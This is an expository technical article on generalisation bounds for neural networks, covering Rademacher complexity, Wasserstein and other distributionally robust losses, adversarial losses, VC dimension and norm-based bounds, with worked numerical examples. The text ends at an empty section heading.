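# Generalisation bounds for robust losses that do not grow with the size of the model

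## Training loss, true loss and robust losses

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a machine-learning model can do on new data than on its training data. Classical bounds weaken as the class of possible models gets richer. For neural networks, this usually happens as the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) grows, and modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples.

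An engineer who expects tampered images, corrupted records or a change in the source of the data will judge a model by a robust loss, which is its worst error over some range of altered data. This adds a second difficulty, because robust losses can generalise much worse than ordinary ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network that reached about 96% accuracy on perturbed training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but only 47% on perturbed test images. A useful bound for a robust loss must hold at the sample size at hand and not grow with the network. The clearest example of a bound that does both is the one for the holistic robust loss in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023), which depends on the size of the data space and not on the number of weights.

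### Why a bound has to cover every model at once

A learner receives $n$ independent examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from an unknown distribution $P$. Each example $z=(x,y)$ pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$. A loss $\ell(f,z)$ scores the mistake that a model $f$ makes on $z$. Take it to lie between 0 and 1, so that the average of a loss that just counts mistakes is an error rate. The true (population) loss and the training (empirical) loss are

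$$L(f)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(f,z)],\qquad \hat L_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f,z_i),$$

and the generalisation gap is $L(f)-\hat L_n(f)$, with the same $f$ in both terms. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, put an absolute value around the difference. The one-sided version is enough for someone who has a low training loss in hand and wants to know whether to trust it.

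If the learner fixes $f$ before seeing any data, the gap is easy to control. The training loss is then an average of $n$ independent numbers whose mean is the true loss, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$ the right-hand side is 1.5 percentage points, however large the model.

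Training picks $f$ because it did well on these particular examples, so Hoeffding's bound for a single model chosen in advance no longer applies. Suppose 1,000 models guess between two labels by coin flips, and a learner tests all of them on 100 examples. Every model has a true error of 50%, but more often than not, the best one gets at least 66 examples right. If the learner keeps that model, its training error is at most 34%, which is at least 16 points below its true error. For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's bound limits this gap to 15 points with 99% confidence at the same sample size.

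Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show where exactly the trouble sits. Let $\hat f$ minimise the training loss and let $f^*$ minimise the true loss. Then

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\big[L(\hat f)-\hat L_n(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat L_n(\hat f)-\hat L_n(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat L_n(f^*)-L(f^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero, by the choice of $\hat f$. The last bracket concerns $f^*$, which does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality takes care of it. That leaves $L(\hat f)-\hat L_n(\hat f)$, whose model varies with the data. The usual remedy is to control the worst gap over the whole class $\mathcal F$ of models that training could have produced. A uniform finite-sample bound does this for a stated $n$:

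$$\Pr\Big(L(f)\le\hat L_n(f)+B(n,\delta)\ \text{ for all } f\in\mathcal F\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The "for all" is inside the probability, so the bound holds even if the learner chooses $f$ after seeing the training data, by any method. The bound is vacuous if $B(n,\delta)$ is 1 or more, because no loss here exceeds 1.

For a finite class one can simply add up the chances of failure. Let each model break its own limit with probability $\delta/|\mathcal F|$; then the chance that any of them does is at most $\delta$, and

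$$B(n,\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal F|+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the 1,000 coin-flippers that comes to 24 points, which allows a gap of 16. Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so $\log|\mathcal F|$ is infinite and gives no useful bound. One replacement for $\log|\mathcal F|$, given in the University of Washington lecture slides *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning*, is the VC dimension times $\log n$. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two labels. For linear classifiers it is of the order of the number of coordinates, so this kind of bound grows with the model.

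### Rademacher complexity

A finer measure looks at the sample that the learner actually has. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent fair coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\mathcal H$ be the class of functions $z\mapsto\ell(f,z)$ for $f\in\mathcal F$. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(z_i)\Big].$$

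Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random signs. A class with a single function has complexity 0. If the loss counts mistakes and the class can produce every pattern of hits and misses on the sample, the complexity is $1/2$, because some model errs exactly where the signs are positive, and on average half of them are.

The standard Rademacher bound, in the form that Yin and colleagues use, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $f\in\mathcal F$,

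$$L(f)\le\hat L_n(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term is 4.9 percentage points at $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$. It does not depend on the model, so whether the bound is useful depends on the complexity. For the class that can produce every pattern, twice the complexity is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

The arguments for robust losses reuse the proof of this theorem, which introduces a second sample of the same size. The expected value of that sample's average loss is the true loss, so the worst gap over the class is, on average, no larger than the worst difference between the two samples' average losses. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so each difference can be multiplied by a random sign. Splitting the signed differences into two sums gives two copies of the complexity,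 hence the factor 2. This bounds the average worst gap. Replacing one example changes the worst gap by at most $1/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality shows that, with high probability, the gap is within about $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ of its average. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the expected complexity with the complexity on the actual sample, which explains the 3 and the $2/\delta$. Sonoda and colleagues formalised a close variant of the theorem, with the expected complexity, in the Lean proof assistant, so a computer has checked the main line of this argument.

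Yin and colleagues point out that the complexity also bounds the worst gap from below, up to constants. A large complexity therefore means that some model in the class can have a large gap, though training need not find that model.

Linear predictors show that the complexity can stay small while the number of weights grows. Let $f_w(x)=\langle w,x\rangle$, where the Euclidean length of $w$ is at most $W$ and that of every input is at most $X$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the supremum over $w$ is at most $W$ times the length of $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i x_i$. The squared length of that vector averages at most $X^2/n$, because the cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ average to zero. Hence

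$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{XW}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $X=1$, $W=10$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.1, whether the input has ten coordinates or ten million. A loss that changes no faster than the prediction does not increase it. With a different choice of norms, it can depend on the number of input coordinates, $d$. If one instead limits the sum of the absolute weights and the largest coordinate of the input, a factor of $\sqrt{2\log(2d)}$ appears.

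### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

Most classes do not allow such a direct calculation, and one approximates them by finite sets. Measure the distance between two functions by their root-mean-square difference on the sample. The covering number $N(u)$ of the class is the fewest balls of radius $u$ that together contain it. For losses between 0 and 1, Dudley's integral bounds the complexity by

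$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)\le 4\tau+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\tau^{1/2}\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du\qquad\text{for any }0<\tau<\tfrac12 .$$

The constants come from the computer-checked version by Sonoda and colleagues. The integral comes from approximating each function in stages, first from a coarse cover, then from one with half the radius, and so on. The correction between successive approximations lies in a finite set, and a finite set of bounded functions has complexity of order $\sqrt{\log(\text{number of functions})/n}$. Summing over the stages gives the integral. The term $4\tau$ accounts for the error left when the approximation stops.

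As a small example, take a class with $p$ weights, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that changing every weight by at most $u$ changes every loss by at most $u$. A grid with spacing $2u$ along each axis then gives a cover, so $N(u)\le(1/u)^p$ for $u<1/2$. Letting $\tau$ go to zero,

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le12\sqrt{\frac pn}\int_0^{1/2}\sqrt{\log(1/u)}\,du\approx7.5\sqrt{\frac pn}.$$

Twice this drops below 1 only when there are about 230 training examples for each weight. Much of the 230 comes from crude constants, but covering a set of weights normally gives a bound of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) restates a theorem by Simsekli and colleagues that has the same form, up to a logarithm, with the Minkowski dimension of the parameter set in place of $p$. This dimension is the rate at which the set's covering number grows as the balls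 shrink. Covering numbers can also be defined for a set of data points, and those do not involve the weights.

### Adversarial and distributionally robust losses

The adversarial loss of a model on one example is the largest loss that an attacker can cause by changing the input slightly:

$$\tilde\ell_\varepsilon(f,(x,y))=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f,(x',y)).$$

Yin and colleagues use the maximum norm, so every pixel of an image may shift by up to $\varepsilon$. The attacker knows the trained model and does not change the label. Since $\tilde\ell_\varepsilon$ still lies between 0 and 1, the standard Rademacher bound applies to it, with the Rademacher complexity of the class of adversarial losses (the adversarial Rademacher complexity) in place of the ordinary one.

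The distributionally robust loss puts the worst case over whole distributions. Given an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$ of distributions, it is

$$L_{\mathcal U}(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}[\ell(f,z)].$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand should order. In machine learning, $\mathcal U$ is usually a ball of radius $r$ around the empirical distribution $P_n$, which puts mass $1/n$ on each training example. When $r = 0$, the robust loss equals the training loss.

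A bound for a robust loss can compare two different pairs of numbers, and it pays to check which. Yin and colleagues compare the true adversarial loss with the training adversarial loss. Much of the work on distributional robustness instead compares the *ordinary* true loss with the *robust* training loss. For that comparison there is a very short argument, which Zeng and Lam describe as the classical one. If $\mathcal U$ contains the true distribution $P$, then

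$$L(f)\le L_{\mathcal U}(f)\quad\text{for every } f,$$

because $P$ is one of the distributions in the supremum. If the ball contains $P$ with probability $1-\delta$, the inequality holds for all models at once with at least that probability. The complexity of the class never comes up. The cost has moved into the radius: a ball that is big enough to catch $P$ may also contain distributions so bad that the robust training loss is useless as a bound.

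### Ambiguity sets

The choice of distance determines which distributions a ball contains. A $\phi$-divergence, also called an $f$-divergence, is the average of $\phi(t)$ under $P_n$, where $t=dQ/dP_n$ is the density ratio and $\phi$ is a convex function that is zero at $t=1$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has $\phi(t)=t\log t-t+1$, the $\chi^2$-divergence has $(t-1)^2$, and total variation has $\frac12|t-1|$. A ball $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_n)\le r$ contains only reweightings of the training examples. If the order is reversed, $\mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)\le r$, then $Q$ may put mass on unseen points but must keep some on every training example. Neither ball can contain a continuous $P$, so the containment argument needs either a finite data space or a ball that also allows points to move.

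Wasserstein distances supply that allowance. Picture $P_n$ and $Q$ as two piles of sand, and consider all plans for reshaping one into the other. The $q$-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_q(Q,P_n)=\inf_{\text{plans}}\big(\mathbb E[d(z,z')^q]\big)^{1/q},$$

where the plan carries mass from $z'$ to $z$ and $d$ measures how far. As $q$ grows, the longest journeys count for more, and $W_\infty$ records only the longest. For $W_1$ there is a handy estimate: the robust loss is at most the training loss plus $r$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, that is, its steepest rate of change in $z$.

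The Lévy–Prokhorov distance is the smallest $r$ for which some plan moves all but a fraction $r$ of the mass by no more than $r$. It stays small when every point shifts slightly and a few points change arbitrarily. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the averages of a test function under the two distributions. The test functions come from the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions generated by a chosen similarity measure (the kernel). Zeng and Lam favour MMD because high-dimensional data degrades it less.

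To see how much these distances disagree, take 100 training points, each more than 20 units from the others, and alter them in three ways. (MMD depends on the kernel, so the table leaves it out.)

| Change | $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_n)$ | Total variation | $W_1$ | $W_\infty$ | Lévy–Prokhorov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every point by 0.1 in the same direction | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Move one point by 10 | infinite | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
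| Drop half the points and double the weight of the rest | 0.69 | 0.5 | over 10 | over 20 | 0.5 |

A $W_1$ ball of radius 0.1 covers both a small perturbation of every data point and a single extreme outlier, while a KL ball of any radius covers neither.

### The adversarial loss is a distributionally robust loss

The $W_\infty$ column leads to a useful identity. For any distribution $P$,

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\tilde\ell_\varepsilon(f,z)\big]=\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{z'\sim Q}[\ell(f,z')].$$

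*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the lemma by showing an inequality in each direction. Moving every example to the worst point within distance $\varepsilon$ gives a distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball whose expected loss equals the adversarial loss, so the robust loss over the ball is at least the adversarial loss. Conversely, any $Q$ in the ball can be reached by a transport plan that moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$. The loss at each new point is then at most the adversarial loss at the old one, so the expected loss under $Q$ is at most the adversarial loss. The lemma assumes that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that the robust loss over the $W_\infty$ ball lies between the adversarial loss at $\varepsilon$ and the adversarial loss at any larger radius.

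A general transport plan can change both inputs and labels, but an attacker changes only inputs. *Adversarial flows* (2024) therefore uses a distance that acts like $W_\infty$ on the inputs and is infinite if any mass moves to a different label.

The identity gives the training adversarial loss when $P$ is $P_n$ and the true adversarial loss when $P$ is the true distribution. Since $W_q\le W_\infty$ for every $q$, each $W_q$ ball contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius, so the adversarial loss is never larger than the corresponding $W_q$-robust loss. A guarantee for a Wasserstein loss therefore also covers small adversarial perturbations. It may be loose, because the $W_1$ ball also allows for the single point that moves by 10.

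### Three meanings of "dimension-free"

Papers use "dimension-free", and relatives such as "size-independent", for three different achievements.

A bound is free of the *model-class dimension* if it does not grow with the parameter count $p$ or with a capacity measure such as the VC dimension. Zeng and Lam prove such a bound on $L(\hat f)-L(f^*)$, where $\hat f$ now minimises a distributionally robust loss. Their bound depends on only one member of the class, $f^*$.

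A bound can be independent of the *data dimension* $d$, the number of input coordinates. Wasserstein balls make this difficult. According to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), the direct way to ensure that the ball contains $P$ needs a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, and $50{,}000^{-1/3072}$ is about 0.996, so the radius barely shrinks even with that much data. Newer results need a radius of only order $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.0045 for CIFAR-10, but their constants often depend on the model class, as Zeng and Lam observe. Yin and colleagues also use "dimension dependence" to mean dependence on the input dimension. In their linear classifiers $p$ and $d$ are equal, so the two senses are easy to confuse.

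A bound can also be independent of *architecture size*, meaning the depth and width of a network. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) is about bounds of this kind, under limits on the norms of the weights. It discusses an earlier bound that has no explicit dependence on width but still grows exponentially with depth, even when every layer has norm at most 1. The bounds in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) depend on the operator norms of the weights and the geometry of the training and test sets. If those norms rise as a network gets bigger, the bounds can rise too.

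In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026), "dimension-free" means that the bound does not depend on parameter count, depth or width. The convergence rate, $n^{-1/(d^*+2)}$ up to a logarithm, still depends on the intrinsic dimension $d^*$ of the data. This PAC-Bayes bound limits the average loss of a randomly chosen model, and includes a penalty that grows with how far the data moved the distribution over models. Vashishtha computes the penalty from a partition of the data space into cells, and reports certificates of 8.8% to 9.4% on the MNIST digit images for networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million parameters. These percentages are not valid guarantees, because the theorem cannot be right as it stands. It allows any partition, and with a single cell the penalty is zero, so it would guarantee a tiny gap between training loss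 and true loss even for a network that had memorised random labels.

Chu's *Concave Certificates* analysis removes depth, width and the diameter of the inputs from the gap between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity. The accompanying generalisation bound replaces the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate with a transport budget of order $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data, so the bound depends on that dimension instead of the size of the network.

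## Why bounds that count parameters fail for deep networks

For a class with $p$ weights, the grid argument above gave a bound of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, and the VC dimension leads to much the same place. The VC bound in the University of Washington slides is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{v\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension. The bound is useful only if $v$ is far smaller than the number of training examples.

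A typical network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and repeats this layer after layer. Let $v(p,D)$ be the largest VC dimension of any ReLU network with $p$ weights and $D$ layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that

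$$c\,pD\log(p/D)\;\le\; v(p,D)\;\le\; C\,pD\log p$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. Up to a logarithm, then, the VC dimension is the number of weights times the depth. Because of the lower bound, no general formula in $p$ and $D$ can do much better.

Depth matters because a single weight can store many labels. In the proof of the lower bound, each input is a pair $(j,i)$, with $N$ choices for $j$ and $m$ for $i$. For each $j$, the weight $a_j$ stores the labels of all pairs $(j,i)$ as its binary digits. The first layer selects $a_j$, and the later layers remove its digits until they reach the $i$-th. A network with enough layers to read all the digits can therefore produce any labelling of the $Nm$ inputs with on the order of $N+m$ weights.

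### The numbers for a real network

ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has 11.2 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. That gives

$$\sqrt{\frac pn}=\sqrt{\frac{11{,}200{,}000}{50{,}000}}\approx 15,$$

so the bound is vacuous. Including the 18 layers raises this to about 63, before any constants or logarithms.

Limiting the weights to finite precision does not fix the problem. If each weight is a 32-bit number, there are at most $2^{32p}$ different networks, so the finite-class bound from the previous section applies with all its constants. That bound is about 50, and it would still be 8.8 with one bit per weight. With 32-bit weights, it drops below 1 only at about 124 million training images.

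The actual errors are far from this. In *Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes* (2024), ResNet-18 always reached zero training error on CIFAR-10, and the curve fitted to its test error has a minimum of 9.5%. The minimum is 36.3% for a fully connected network with 12.8 million weights, only slightly more than ResNet-18 has. So the parameter count gives the wrong size for the gap between training and test error, and it is also a poor guide to which architectures generalise well.

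The generalisation gap does not have to grow with the size of the network. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) reports that the gap stayed almost flat across versions of a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of channels, and therefore weights, in each layer. One possible explanation it gives is that larger networks finish training closer to their initial weights, which suggests measuring how far the weights have moved instead of counting them.

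### Networks that fit random labels

Better constants alone are unlikely to make these vacuous bounds useful, given an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained standard networks on the result, keeping the images, architectures and optimiser settings the same. The table gives their results without regularisation, that is, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

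| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

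Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks still fitted the training labels, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. Test accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, because the labels were unrelated to the images. The networks could also fit the labels of images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the test error rose steadily with their share.

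Regularisation does not explain the difference. Weight decay and cropping together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

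A VC bound holds for every data distribution, including one whose labels are random. On that distribution, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points. Unless the training sample was one of the rare ones on which the bound fails, $B(50{,}000,\delta)$ must be at least about 0.9 for this architecture. The same $B$ applies to the true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Better constants cannot bring the bound below about 0.9, because the network really does generalise that badly on random labels.

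With two classes and a loss that counts mistakes, Rademacher complexity is the same for true and random labels, even though it depends on the sample. Changing a label turns a correct prediction into a mistake and vice versa, which has the same effect on the complexity as flipping one of the random signs. If the class can fit every labelling of the sample, the complexity is $1/2$ and the bound is vacuous, as in the previous section. (Zhang and colleagues give the value as 1 because they measure classifiers with outputs $\pm1$ instead of losses.) Their experiment shows only that training could fit the random labellings they tried, but it would be odd if those were unusually easy to fit.

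Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. They project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and sort them as $t_1<\dots<t_n$. They choose thresholds with $b_1<t_1<b_2<t_2<\dots<b_n<t_n$ and give hidden unit $j$ the output $\max(t-b_j,0)$. Unit $j$ outputs zero on every input before the $j$-th, so the matrix of outputs is triangular with a positive diagonal, and therefore invertible. Some choice of output weights then produces the required labels. For CIFAR-10 this takes 103,072 weights, less than a hundredth of the number in ResNet-18.

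A bound can avoid these problems by covering only networks with small weights, or by including a term computed from the trained network that is larger after training on random labels. It can also depend on the training algorithm, although Zhang and colleagues point out that one standard tool of this kind, uniform stability, does not depend on the labels either. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, observes that optimisation also succeeds on random labels, so a proof that training converges may reveal nothing about generalisation.

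### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

The bound $XW/\sqrt n$ for linear predictors depends on the lengths of the inputs ($X$) and of the weight vector ($W$), not on the number of weights. Norm-based bounds are meant to do the same for networks with weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_D$. The two most important norms are the spectral norm $\|A\|_\sigma$, which is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

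A useful bound cannot depend on norms alone, because doubling all $D$ matrices in a ReLU network multiplies its outputs by $2^D$ without changing any of its classifications. Dividing by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, corrects for this because the margin grows by the same factor.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this type. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network and every $\gamma>0$, the true error rate is at most the fraction of training examples with margin $\gamma$ or less, plus a term of order

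$$\frac{X\,R_A\log h}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad R_A=\prod_{i=1}^D\|A_i\|_\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^D\left(\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

up to further logarithms. Here $h$ is the largest width, and $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the rows of $A$. The reference matrices $M_i$ are fixed in advance, and can be zero or, for example, the initial weights. The parameter count has gone, and width appears explicitly only in a logarithm.

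The proof covers the class one layer at a time. The size of a cover for one layer depends mainly on the norm of the layer's matrix and only logarithmically on the matrix's dimensions. An approximation error in one layer passes through all the later layers, each of which can multiply the error by the spectral norm of its own matrix, so the bound contains the product of these norms. Dudley's integral turns the cover into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

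That argument first requires fixed limits on the norms, which ordinary training does not impose. The standard solution is to sort networks into classes with complexity at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and divide $\delta$ among the classes. The bound then holds for all networks at once, with a right-hand side that depends on the network and includes a small additional logarithmic term.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by $R_A$ and the size of the inputs, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalised margins also stabilised during training while the weights kept growing. So the bound correctly ranks random labels as worse than true ones, which parameter counting can't do because the network has the same number of parameters in both cases. But the bound's numerical value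 can be too large to be useful. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) gives a value of 12,557.3 for a two-layer network with 400 hidden units, trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs.

### The price: products of norms

The bound of Bartlett and colleagues grows with depth even in the best case. If the reference matrices are zero, every term in the sum is at least 1, so the sum contributes a factor of at least $D^{3/2}$. The ratio $X\prod_i\|A_i\|_\sigma/\gamma$ cannot be much below 1, because the product limits the size of the outputs and therefore of the margins. The bound is then roughly $\sqrt{D^3/n}$, which reaches 1 at about 37 layers with 50,000 examples.

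Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir reduced the dependence on depth in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. An earlier argument had peeled off one layer at a time, paying the layer's Frobenius norm and a factor of 2 for the ReLU, which makes $2^D$ in all. They peel inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end. The $2^D$ becomes $D\log 2$, and a good choice of scale leaves only its square root. If layer $j$ has Frobenius norm at most $F_j$, the result for a network with a single output is

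$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{X\left(\sqrt{2D\log2}+1\right)}{\sqrt n}\prod_{j=1}^D F_j .$$

A second theorem removes the remaining $\sqrt D$. Suppose that the product of the spectral norms is at least $\Gamma$. Up to logarithms in $n$, the complexity of the losses is then at most of order

$$\frac{X}{\gamma}\prod_{j=1}^D F_j\cdot\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt{\log\left(\prod_j F_j/\Gamma\right)}}{n^{1/4}},\ \sqrt{\frac Dn}\right\},$$

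where the logarithm counts as 1 if it is smaller. The idea behind the first term is rather pretty. A matrix's Frobenius norm is at least its spectral norm, with equality only if it has rank one. If the two products are not far apart and there are many layers, some layer must be close to rank one. Such a layer passes on a single number, so everything after it is a function of one variable, and well-behaved functions of one variable have low complexity however many layers compute them. In practice the gain is small. With 50,000 examples, the first term is the smaller one only for networks of more than about 224 layers.

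The larger problem is that the bound is multiplied by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. For a network with 18 layers, 50,000 training examples and inputs of Euclidean length 1, the bound on $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n$ is 0.027 if every Frobenius norm is 1, but about 7,000 if every norm is 2. Even 2 is a small value, since a layer that only copies 512 numbers has a Frobenius norm of 22.6. Golowich and colleagues say that their assumption of a bounded product is restrictive in practice. "Size-independent" here means that the bound does not grow with the network if the product of norms does not.

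The copying layer has a spectral norm of only 1, but Golowich and colleagues prove that restricting spectral norms alone does not generally remove the dependence on width. The complexity of networks restricted only in this way can be as large as the product of the norms times $\sqrt{h/n}$, where $h$ is the width, up to constants and the scale of the inputs and the loss. They also show that a bound based only on the norm of each layer must generally contain a product of norms. For more than one layer, their construction uses an activation function that does not act on each coordinate separately, so it does not fully cover ReLU networks.

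*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) takes an intermediate approach, using the Frobenius norm for the first layer and spectral norms for the others. This gives a bound that is independent of the network's size. But even for linear predictors with many outputs and a Frobenius norm of at most $B$, the number of examples needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ is $2^{B^2/\epsilon^2}$, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. With $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the exponent is of the order of 100. A matching lower bound shows that this exponential dependence cannot be avoided.

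### Refinements in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses structure in trained networks that parameter counts and norms do not capture. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses the tendency of deep networks to learn low-rank weight matrices. An $h \times h$ matrix of rank $r$ has about $2hr$ free parameters instead of $h^2$. The number of examples required correspondingly grows like $hrD^2$, compared with $h^2D^2$ for parameter counting. For width 1,000 and rank 10, each layer has 20,000 effective parameters instead of a million, and the bound is about seven times smaller.

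Real weight matrices are only approximately of low rank, so the proof splits each one into two parts. The part with large singular values has low rank, so its parameters can be counted. The remainder has a small norm, so the proof uses a norm-based bound for it. The user can choose the balance between the two parts for each layer after training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting bounds grew more slowly with width than earlier ones, but the comparison leaves out constants and logarithms, and the MNIST networks had extra linear layers and strong weight decay to encourage low rank. Ledent and colleagues concede that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless aggressively optimised.

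*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the fact that a classifier usually has far fewer outputs than hidden units per layer, so most small changes to the weights have no effect on the outputs. Accounting for this replaces a factor of $h^2$ in an earlier bound with the number of outputs, which is ten for CIFAR-10.

Another approach measures how far the weights move from their initial values. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks with up to 262,144 hidden units, on tasks such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. The widest network has about 270 million weights for 13,007 training images, so $\sqrt{p/n}$ is about 144. These networks are good tests of a bound that should not depend on width, but they are very different from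 deep networks with many classes.

### What a practitioner would gain

A uniform bound that does not depend on the parameter count would guarantee an upper limit on a network's test loss, given its training loss. The guarantee would hold for whichever network an engineer ended up with, even after they had tried a dozen architectures, doubled the width, changed the optimiser, stopped training early or started again, all on the same data.

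Bounds tied to a training method offer a more limited guarantee. The main term in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* depends on the gradients of the loss along the training path. It tracks the true generalisation gap well and rises when labels are noisy, but it cannot certify a network whose training history is unknown. Other bounds apply to a different network from the one in use. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) therefore records whether each published certificate it compares covers the trained network itself, a randomised or compressed version, or a surrogate.

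A held-out test set can already be used to bound a network's expected loss, whatever the network's size. The test images play no part in training, so Hoeffding's bound for a single fixed model applies to the trained network. For ordinary losses this is hard to beat, and a uniform bound would mainly save data and allow repeated model selection. The case for a uniform bound is stronger for robust losses. Good performance on a test set from the old source does not guarantee good performance on a new one, and adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which the test loss under attack rises while the training loss keeps falling.

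The random-label experiment shows that zero ordinary training loss cannot by itself guarantee a low true loss, because a network that has memorised random labels also has zero training loss. A valid bound must therefore include a term that is large for that network. In norm-based bounds, this term is the product of norms divided by the margin. The robust training loss could also be this term. A network may fit every random label exactly and still fail when the training images shift slightly, since nearby images can carry different labels. A bound on the true loss in terms of the *robust* training loss could therefore hold for networks of any size without contradicting the experiment.

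## Covering the data distribution instead of the models

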